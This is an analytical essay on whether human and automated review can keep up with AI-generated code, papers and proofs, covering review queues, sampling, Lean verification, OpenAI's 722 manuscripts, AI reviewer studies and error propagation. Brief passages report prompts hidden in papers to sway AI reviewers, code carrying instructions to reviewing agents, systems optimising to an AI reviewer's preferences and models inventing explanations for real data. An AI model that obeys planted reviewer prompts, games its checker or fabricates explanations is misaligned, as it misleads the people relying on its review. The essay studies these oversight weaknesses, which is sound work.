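| Escaped, with automated review that finds 31% | 22 | 68 |
| Escape rate with automated review | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Even in the favourable case, three times as many defects reach users. To keep the total at its original level, automated review would have to find about 94% of the defects that people miss. A constant defect rate may be good enough if the extra changes bring proportionate benefits, but the total matters more if a single defect can cause a disaster.

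The example counts every human review equally, including approvals without comment. If those approvals find nothing, the escape rate rises from about 3.8% to 4.4%, and automated review needs to find only about 18% of the remaining defects to cancel the rise. The drop in human review then does less harm, but only because the reviews were catching fewer defects from the start. However, reviewers whose load has doubled may miss more defects. If they find 50% instead of 60%, the rate in the original example rises to 3.3% instead of 3.0%.

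The follow-up data could easily miss a change of this size. A difference of 0.3 points with the published p-value of 0.78 implies a margin of error of about 2 points either way, while the escape rate in the example rises by less than one point. The data also compare AI-labelled changes with other changes, not the periods before and after coverage fell. The flat figures could therefore reflect either no loss of quality or a fourfold rise in escaped defects, as in the example without automated review.

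### Other evidence on code review

The company is probably not typical, because it had generous budgets, many new repositories and a public target. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether scrutiny is falling.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviews also took longer, with a 3.5-fold rise in review time, which suggests that the reviewers were overloaded. They may have become complacent or learned which agent changes were safe. Approval rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show how many approved changes were faulty.

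Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. People seem to have become more careful about checking agents' work before merging it.

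But it is unclear who should count as a reviewer. In the same data, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. For catching errors, I would count the developer as partly independent, because the developer didn't write the code but may share a misunderstanding in the instructions that produced it.

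A few prolific contributors can also distort the averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. The review rate dropped below 30% for the contributors who submitted the most, whether or not they showed signs of using AI. This suggests that the chance of review depends more on volume than on whether a machine wrote the code, as the queue model would also predict.

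The most widely quoted numbers come from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time was 91% higher and their bug counts 9% higher. These figures are consistent with a bottleneck at review, but the company has an interest in selling ways to find bottlenecks, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

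### Journals and conferences

Unlike a software company, a journal publishes nothing until an editor accepts it, so more submissions mean more work for editors and longer waits, but not necessarily more unchecked papers. The best data come from *Organization Science*, a management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined the journal's 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 of its reviews since January 2021.

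Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the period the paper describes as before ChatGPT, so the comparison may understate the rise. Estimates from AI-detection software suggest that AI use accounts for nearly all of the growth, since the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how many submissions editors handled for each invitation to revise.

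| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Submissions per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 8 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 8 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 18 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 32 |

Editors had to handle about four times as many heavily AI-written submissions as mostly human-written ones to find one worth revising. This does not show that AI made the papers worse, because the link between the AI score and the editors' decision was no longer statistically significant when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more, but the editors' workload is the same whatever the cause.

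The journal kept up by recruiting more people, going from 6 deputy editors to 11 and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, so capacity grew faster than submissions. Workloads stayed steady for deputy editors and reviewers and fell in some cases for senior editors, although some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. This shows that human review does not always fall behind. But the journal's volume grew by 42%, compared with 210% at the software company, and the extra labour came from volunteers. The journal probably could not keep doubling its editors every few years.

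By early 2026, over 30% of the reviews also showed some AI writing. AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same manuscript, after allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. This is worrying for automated research, where many of the errors are in the data and code. Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that these reviews changed editors' decisions, perhaps because editors ignored them. If so, the reviews did little direct harm, but a paper that appeared to have three reviews may in effect have had only two.

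A rejected paper can also use up reviewing time elsewhere. Most of the rejected papers could not be traced, but 1.9% of the heavily AI-written ones had appeared in some journal, compared with 0.8% of those with little AI writing. None of the heavily AI-written papers appeared in a selective journal. The 1.9% is about eight papers, which is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that a paper can still be published after careful editors at one journal reject it.

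Conferences have less time to adapt because they review everything at once. According to Gartenberg and colleagues, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023. They say the increase overwhelmed the reviewers and let some AI-generated research into the programme. AI research was growing quickly anyway, so writing tools are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

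### Limiting, sampling and rubber-stamping

If reviewers cannot read everything and the team does not add more reviewers, the team can turn work away, review only part of it, or approve work without reading it.

In *The Final Bottleneck*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) argues for turning work away. He points to OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests, many of which will be too out of date to merge by the time anyone reads them. He compares letting such a queue grow to buying a bigger bathtub to prevent an overflow. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust, and sometimes stops taking contributions for a while.

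In the queue with 50 arrivals a day and a capacity of 40, turning away 14 changes a day would cut the average delay to a quarter of a day. But some of those changes would have been useful, and newcomers would have fewer chances to earn trust. A company can limit intake with less waste by telling its agents to produce less, but it then loses some of the speed it bought them for. Ronacher is not sure that limits will last if machines keep getting faster.

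*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) notes that guidelines from the software security organisation OWASP and the operating system project Debian require human review of every pull request, while some companies are building software with little or no human involvement. If people follow a human-review rule and reviewing capacity is fixed, the number of merged changes cannot exceed that capacity. If reviewers don't have enough time to follow the rule properly, they may approve more changes without reading them.

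Catalini and colleagues derive a limit on a system's output that depends on how much of it people can check. Suppose people verify 80% of the output, and 10% of the output departs from what they intended. If errors are equally common in the verified and unverified parts, 2% of the output is both unverified and wrong. A firm that can tolerate 10 such items a day should then cap the system at 500 items a day. Verifying 90% would double the cap to 1,000, so the extra output can make up for the expense of more review.

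Reviewing only a sample lets a team keep more of its output. Catalini and colleagues expect sampling to become unavoidable, and He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. The choice of sample matters a lot. Suppose a team produces 50 changes a day but has time to review only 25 properly. Ten changes affect sensitive code and each have a 20% chance of a defect. The other 40 are routine and each have a 1.25% chance, so the average is still 5%. If reviewers find 60% of the defects in the changes they read, the results are as follows.

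| How the team chooses 25 changes | Defects caught per day |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 |
| Sensitive changes first, then random | 1.31 |
| The same, but with half the sensitive changes wrongly labelled routine | 1.00 |

In this example, reviewing sensitive changes first catches 75% more defects with the same effort, and it still beats choosing at random when half of the risk labels are wrong. But a team that never reviews supposedly safe changes can't find out that its labels are wrong, so every change should have some chance of review. If a team reviews a random 300 of the changes it would otherwise skip and finds no defects, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the changes it would otherwise skip contain a defect its reviewers would notice.

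Approving work without reading it is the easiest response, because it clears the queue without anyone having to refuse work or admit that some of it will go unreviewed. It is also hard to detect, because an approval without comment doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the change. At the software company, about half of all pull requests got a human approval without comment both before and after the rise in volume. Some of those reviewers will have read the change carefully and found nothing to say, while others may have barely opened it.

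Rubber-stamping a review is worse than openly skipping it, even when both let through the same defects. Review coverage looks higher than it is, so managers have less reason to hire reviewers or slow the agents down. Later readers may also trust the code more because someone's name is on the approval. A team that openly skips some reviews at least has a list of the changes that nobody checked, and it can start with that list when something breaks.

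## What tests, proofs and AI reviewers can check

A team that can't read everything can have machines do some of the checking. How much reading this saves depends on what passing a check guarantees. Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing means the claim is true, and by how hard it is for a system to pass when it is wrong. The table condenses their eight levels into five, from strongest to weakest.

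| Check | What a pass means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the claim people had in mind |
| Executable test | The program gave the expected result on the inputs tried | All other inputs, and whether the expected result was right |
| Physical experiment | An instrument gave a certain reading | What the instrument can't detect, and why the result occurred |
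| Human judgement | An informed person found no serious fault | Whatever the person missed or had no time to read |
| Model opinion | A language model found no serious fault | The same, plus any blind spots the model shares with the author |

The ranking reflects how little a check depends on anyone's judgement, not how often it is right. A careful expert is a better guide than a badly written test. Claims within one project can also get different checks. In an example from Ding and colleagues, AI systems schedule telescope observations. Follow-up observations can show whether a system was right to look at something, but nothing checks what it concludes from the light it records. They warn that a strong check on one claim often makes related claims seem more credible, even though it never tested them.

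### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a *type*, the kind of label that programming languages use to tell numbers from text. A proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by using a fixed set of rules to confirm that every function receives and returns objects of the right type.

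A proof checker applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, and confident prose doesn't affect the result. A proof can also cover every case at once, which a test rarely can. For example, a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In an early example, a typo in one of the school-level problems OpenAI used for a theorem prover gave a second formula for the function *f* instead of defining another function, *g*. Polu (2022), who worked on the project, agreed in a public chat that this made the problem much easier, but pointed out that the proof was still valid for the statement as written.

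A slip in a formal statement can make it worthless. Suppose a problem's assumptions are that *f*(*x*) equals both *ax* + *b* and *bx* + *a* for every *x*, and that *a* and *b* are different. Setting *x* to 0 gives *a* = *b*, which contradicts the assumption that they are different. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion from these assumptions.

Experts make these mistakes fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote 50 formal statements by hand, reviewed them, and then had Claude and GPT models look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the theorem as published was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes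 for statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

Language models are useful for finding such errors. Lean reduces the human review a proof needs, because reading a statement takes much less time than reading a proof. But someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

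Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to OpenAI documentation cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). OpenAI said that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unformalised ones could contain errors. In August it had released only ten results, and the model formalised all of them, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The share of results with the strongest check therefore fell by more than half as output rose, even though a machine can do the formalising. Formalisation also takes computing time. For a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, the model needed about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

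OpenAI had reason to be careful with unformalised proofs. In February it had published attempts at ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI initially considered one of its attempts likely correct, but changed its assessment after outside criticism (*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, 2026).

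Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error in the October release that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses. A faithful Lean formalisation would have exposed the sign error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that depended on it.

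Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. On either account, the error was found after OpenAI had made the work public.

Since then, mathematicians have looked at only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London examined 30 manuscripts in number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. Other mathematicians complained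 that some of the writing was close to unreadable. Unreadable proofs are hard to check or learn from, even when they are correct.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports stronger evidence of errors. An AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the preprints were better than the error count suggests. However, the paper presents these cases as evidence that OSVerify works well, and 11 preprints on famous problems are not a representative sample.

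A Lean file does not settle every dispute either. On the day of the October release, three mathematicians published a preprint arguing that parts of the Navier–Stokes proof do not match their formalisations. If they are right, the kernel may have correctly verified something other than the argument people read. Lean also can't show that a result is new or properly credited. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting August results, both of which had Lean certificates, used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

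A check that anyone could run may also go unused. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searched 38 of the October families for reusable ideas and recorded which ones had formalisations. Xie says that the survey compiled none of the Lean code and doesn't certify the proofs. This is reasonable for a survey, but readers of later work may not notice the caveat.

Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI would have lost little by this, since it could have announced the rest as they were formalised. It would also have saved mathematicians from looking for sign errors and given them more time to judge whether the formal statements matched the manuscripts' claims and whether the results mattered.

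### Proofs outside mathematics

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (November 2026), Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov propose extending this kind of checking to other sciences. In their scheme, an agent proposes a model of a problem, lists the model's assumptions, and writes a Lean proof that the answer follows from them. A person then approves or rejects the assumptions and checks that the conclusion answers the original question. If the person objects, the agent revises its work.

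They tried this on four small tasks, such as estimating the number of fish in a lake and predicting how long a cup of coffee takes to cool. Two agents, one based on Claude and one on GPT, worked separately on each task, and all eight attempts ended with an accepted proof and a correct answer. The full proofs totaled 2,277 lines, and a person had to read 292 of them, or about 13%. Some attempts needed several rounds, and one agent went through six human reviews and 43 Lean checks on the lake task.

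The person's 13% contains most of what could be scientifically wrong. In one task, someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50, and the agent has to predict the next draw. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent assumes a beta distribution, a common choice for an uncertain proportion, the chance that the next ball is black is

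(0.75*s* + 10) / (*s* + 10),

where *s* is larger if the boxes are more alike. If the standard deviation describes the actual contents of the boxes, *s* is about 28 and the answer is 81.5%. If it describes the process that fills them, *s* is about 18 and the answer is 84%. Lean would accept a correct derivation of either number. The difference hardly matters for balls, but a similar choice in a drug trial could determine whether a treatment appears to work.

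Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that scientists usually support a theory by testing its predictions, and that no amount of data can prove the theory without further assumptions. Their method should help most where the reasoning is long and the assumptions are few and familiar. It would help much less with common faults in automated research, such as leaked data or a weak baseline, unless the person using it thinks to ask about them. The four tasks are also too simple to show whether people can spot a bad assumption among hundreds of lines of Lean.

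### Tests that reject correct work

Most automated checking of software uses tests because they are much easier to write than proofs. Tests can miss faults, as a million checks missed the regressions in Bun. They can also fail a correct program, which matters because developers use test scores to decide which programs to keep and how much to trust the models that write them.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, was meant to contain only tasks with fair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder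 set of tasks, and found tests that reject correct solutions there too.

Flawed tests can favor models that have memorized the answers. Suppose the tests require a function to have a particular name that the task description never mentions. A model that works from the description will probably fail, while a model that reproduces the original fix from its training data will pass. If the flawed tests for all 82 tasks rejected every solution that wasn't memorized, a model that had memorized none could score no more than about 84%. The tests probably reject only some of those solutions, but a score close to 100% on such a benchmark is still a reason for suspicion as well as praise.

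In an automated search, a test like this would discard correct programs and keep ones that fit its quirks. People can find the problem by reading the programs that failed, but few would think to do so when many others are passing. AlphaEvolve's check on matrix multiplication avoids both errors because it compares the output with an exact answer, but most software has no such answer.

### Experiments and expert judgement

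For physical experiments, Ding and colleagues give the example of robotic laboratories that make thin films, measure how well electric charge moves through them, and use the measurements to choose the next recipe. If the software predicts that a film will perform well but the measurements show otherwise, the laboratory drops the film.

The measurement applies only to the samples and the range of recipes the laboratory tried. A language model can also run a correct protocol, get a real measurement and attach an invented explanation to it, and nothing in the laboratory will catch this. Ding and colleagues rank experiments just below software tests. For a claim about the physical world, though, a good experiment is usually the better check, because a program can pass all its tests and still simulate the world wrongly.

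Human judgement is the usual check on everything else, including whether an explanation makes sense and whether a question was worth asking, but it is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Much of this disagreement may be about taste rather than errors, but acceptance is still weak evidence that a paper is right.

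### How good AI reviewers are

Kim and colleagues tested whether language models can do better. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals and collected the human reviews of each. Three AI agents reviewed the original manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, without treating either the human or the AI reviews as the standard. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and well supported.

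| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but more of their criticisms were worthwhile. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The comparison is slightly uneven because the agents could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to give evidence for each, while the human reviewers had no limit and often included small points. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

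These percentages measure the quality of the criticisms, not how many of a paper's faults the reviewers found. For the number of faults found, the study can only compare reviewers with one another. The three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the points that human reviewers made, so replacing the human reviewers would have lost more than half of those points. But no human reviewer raised 26% of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them, which seems right on this evidence.

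The AAAI-26 conference tried AI review on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track in less than a day, for less than a dollar each. The system looked for different kinds of fault at each stage of its review, and could run code and search the web. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

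Authors and reviewers submitted 5,834 survey responses. On average, they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest difference in finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. About 49% of the conference's reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. People chose whether to respond, so the survey may over-represent those with strong opinions.

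Biswas and colleagues measured detection directly by having a language model insert errors into published papers. The system found 64% of the 783 errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness, at 76%, and worst on claims about a paper's significance, at 45%. In that category, it found some errors at an earlier stage but left them out of the final review. Real errors may be harder to find than inserted ones. Another language model also judged whether each review had caught the error.

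In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. These bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement. That share is also close to the 31% that kept the escape rate constant in the earlier example, although the bugs behind incidents may not resemble other defects. The figure also doesn't count false alarms, which take time to investigate.

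All of these figures apply only if authors aren't trying to fool the reviewer. A language model reads its instructions and the work under review as the same kind of text, so an author can add text that sways its verdict without improving the work. Retraction Watch has reported on published papers that contained prompts aimed at AI reviewers. Even without a dishonest author, a system that keeps revising its work until an AI reviewer approves may learn the reviewer's preferences faster than it fixes its mistakes.

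### Shared blind spots

An obvious remedy for a reviewer that misses things is to add another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. More generally, if each misses a share *p* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, three times as much as with independent reviewers.

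Adding more reviewers of the same kind may hardly help. Suppose no current model can detect one error in nine, and each model independently misses 10% of the rest. Each model then misses 20% of all errors, and any two together miss 12%, as above. Ten models would still miss 11%. A person who misses 40% of errors, but independently of the models, would help more than the extra models, because that person and one model together would miss only 8%.

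The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but evidence suggests that AI reviewers tend to make similar criticisms. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from AI reviewers and 3.4% of pairs from human reviewers. The three AI models came from different companies, so mixing suppliers does not guarantee much variety.

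The sixfold difference is partly due to the length of the reviews. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share two, then 2 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If they make nine each and share two, then 2 of 81 match, or 2.5%. The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human reviews about nine. Allowing for this, a typical AI criticism had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a typical human criticism had about 0.3 in another person's. The AI reviewers still overlapped about three times as much, which shows that they notice the same problems and makes it likely that they also miss the same ones.

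*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Anyone who relied on the number of favourable reviews would have wrongly accepted it. OSVerify also runs on frontier models, so the method of checking may sometimes matter more than using a different model.

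### The case for ending code review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) makes the strongest claim for relying on AI reviewers. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that teams should stop requiring people to review code before it is merged. People review code to find defects, enforce a consistent style, pass on knowledge and stay aware of what colleagues are doing, and he argues that agents can now serve all of these goals faster and at lower cost.

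He also thinks the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people must review it, is a "dead end." Reviewers faced with pages of plausible code approve it because the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long, so the review delays the work without providing much assurance. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and he cites research at Microsoft that found reviews rarely catch deep logical bugs. He would have an independent agent review each change, and call in a person only if the agent is uncertain or the change is risky, introduces a new architecture or falls under regulation.

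Monperrus is right that human review, as many companies practise it, is weak. At the software company described earlier, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as automated review spread, and the available measures of quality barely changed. Approving code without reading it catches no bugs, so replacing that approval with an agent that finds even a third of the serious ones would be an improvement.

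The evidence that agents can replace careful reviewers is much weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench, where scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. SWE-bench measures whether a model can write a fix that passes the tests, which is a different skill from finding a fault that the tests miss. The later scores are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's audit found that some of the tests were wrong and that models had seen some of the answers. Monperrus also cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people, but a reviewer can write good comments and still miss many defects, as happened in Kim and colleagues' study.

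He considers the objection that a model may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, and proposes using specialised security models and requiring several independent agents to agree. Adding agents helps only to the extent that they are independent. With the miss rates used above, a second agent would cut missed errors from 20% to 12%, rather than to the 4% expected if the two were fully independent. He also accepts that nobody has fully solved the problem of code that contains instructions to the reviewing agent.

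The more serious problem is his rule for involving people. If a person looks at a routine change only when an agent is uncertain, nobody will look at the errors that every agent confidently misses, which is where a human reviewer would be most useful. Better models would make these errors rarer, but the team wouldn't know how rare, because it would learn about them only from failures.

The rule would work better if people also checked a random sample of the changes that agents approve with confidence, as described earlier. Agents could still approve most routine changes alone, as Monperrus wants, and people might find a blind spot that the agents share before users do.

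## How accepted errors spread and could cause large-scale harm

A mistake that every reviewer misses does little harm while nobody uses the result. The mistake becomes harder to contain once other work builds on the result, which can happen in four main ways.

- *Memory.* An agent saves notes from one session and reads them in the next, so a wrong note becomes a starting assumption.
- *Shared code.* Programs call a faulty function, or agents copy it into new programs.
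- *Citations.* Later papers repeat a claim and cite the original, usually without repeating the experiment.
- *Training data.* A model trains on text or code that contains the error, and may reproduce it in new work.

Agents share notes and code because it helps them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five agents that look for ways to train faults out of language models. The agents keep no memory between sessions except a file of what they tried and how it scored, but they also post their results and code to a shared forum. When the researchers removed the forum in one test, the share of the measured safety gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so the difference is only suggestive. But the forum can also spread mistakes. If one agent wrongly reports a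 good method as a failure, the other four may skip it.

Copying an error also makes it harder to correct. One fix to a faulty function in a shared library can repair all 1,000 programs that call it, once they update. If agents have instead pasted the function into each program, someone has to find 1,000 copies, some of which may have changed. An error in a trained model is even harder to correct because there is no single line to fix.

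### How errors accumulate

Suppose a result depends on 100 steps in a row, and each step has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If checks catch and repair nine in ten errors before the next step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 100 steps are correct rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

These figures assume that the steps fail independently and that any one error spoils the result. Real errors often have a common cause. In the most extreme case, a misread instruction makes every step wrong in 1% of projects, and the other 99% have no errors. Checks can also miss the same errors, so adding a second check that catches nine in ten errors raises the share caught from 90% to 99% only if it is independent of the first.

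Few agents run for 100 steps without help. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of agents in commercial use, most of which took only a handful of steps before a person intervened. A chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time even with no checks.

Later work can also expose earlier errors. Suppose each later step has a 10% chance of revealing any given mistake, which someone then repairs. A mistake in step 1 almost never survives, because any of the 99 later steps could reveal it. About two-thirds of the surviving mistakes come from the last ten steps. The chance of a correct result is again about 90%, without any separate checking.

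Later work exposes a mistake only if the mistake makes something go wrong. People will investigate a bug that crashes the next program, but they have no reason to look for a data leak that raises every later score. Error correction also works better in some fields than in others. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, note that repeated testing has corrected errors well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

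### Fabricated references and a corrected discovery

Errors in published papers can last a long time when they cause no visible failure. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on a study that examined 2.5 million papers and found 2,810 that cited work that does not exist, probably because of AI. Most had one or two such references, but 246 had three or more. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of these papers (about 45), and none of the retractions or corrections dealt with the false references.

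That is about one paper in 890, although one of the study's authors calls the findings "conservative underestimates." A fabricated reference doesn't prove that a paper's own results are wrong. The most worrying cases are the 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trials, because they can affect the guidelines that doctors follow. The article reports no effect on any guideline or patient, so this is evidence that errors persist, but not yet that they cause harm.

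Copied errors are easiest to trace when they are strange. James Heathers, who investigates research fraud, found about 200 papers that shared a few odd mistakes, including a misspelling of the mathematician Kolmogorov's name. He suspects that a paper mill, a business that sells papers to researchers, had sold variants of one original. An ordinary-looking wrong number could spread just as widely and be harder to trace.

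A claim of discovery can also take a long time to correct. In November 2023, the builders of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists raised doubts within months. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say a correction was published in the year before their July 2026 report. According to them, it redefined "new" to mean new to the platform that predicted the compounds, but not necessarily to science, and removed one compound that had leaked from the training data. The original claim therefore stood for at least a year and a half.

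Critics corrected the record in this case, and nobody seems to have been hurt. But they needed expertise in identifying crystals and a reason to examine this particular paper. Few of the papers that automated systems now produce will get that much attention.

### Training on text that models wrote

Researchers have disagreed about whether models get worse when they train on other models' output. The best-known case that they do is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. The rare parts of the original text disappeared first, because anything one model seldom produces is scarce in the next model's training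 data.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that model collapse happens because each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If developers keep the original data and add the new text to it, the error stays within a fixed limit.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a model estimates average height from 100 people, and heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The estimate will typically be off by about 1 cm. The model then invents 100 heights around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. If each generation sees only the newest data, every round adds a fresh error of the same size. Independent errors add as squares, so after *k* generations the typical error is √*k* cm, or 10 cm after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, the new heights are only one part in *k* of the total, and their error shrinks in proportion. The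 typical error is then

√(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*k*²) cm,

which never exceeds 1.28 cm, however many generations there are.

Keeping the original data therefore prevents the decline in this example, but it does not correct the first mistake. If the 100 people happened to be 1 cm taller on average than the whole population, that 1 cm error stays in every later estimate until someone measures more people. Similarly, keeping the old text in a training set stops the model's general quality from collapsing, but does not remove a false claim from the set.

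Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues confirmed that accumulating data keeps models stable. But performance declined slowly when they trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. This setup is closer to working with limited resources. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues argued that, under their theoretical assumptions, even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

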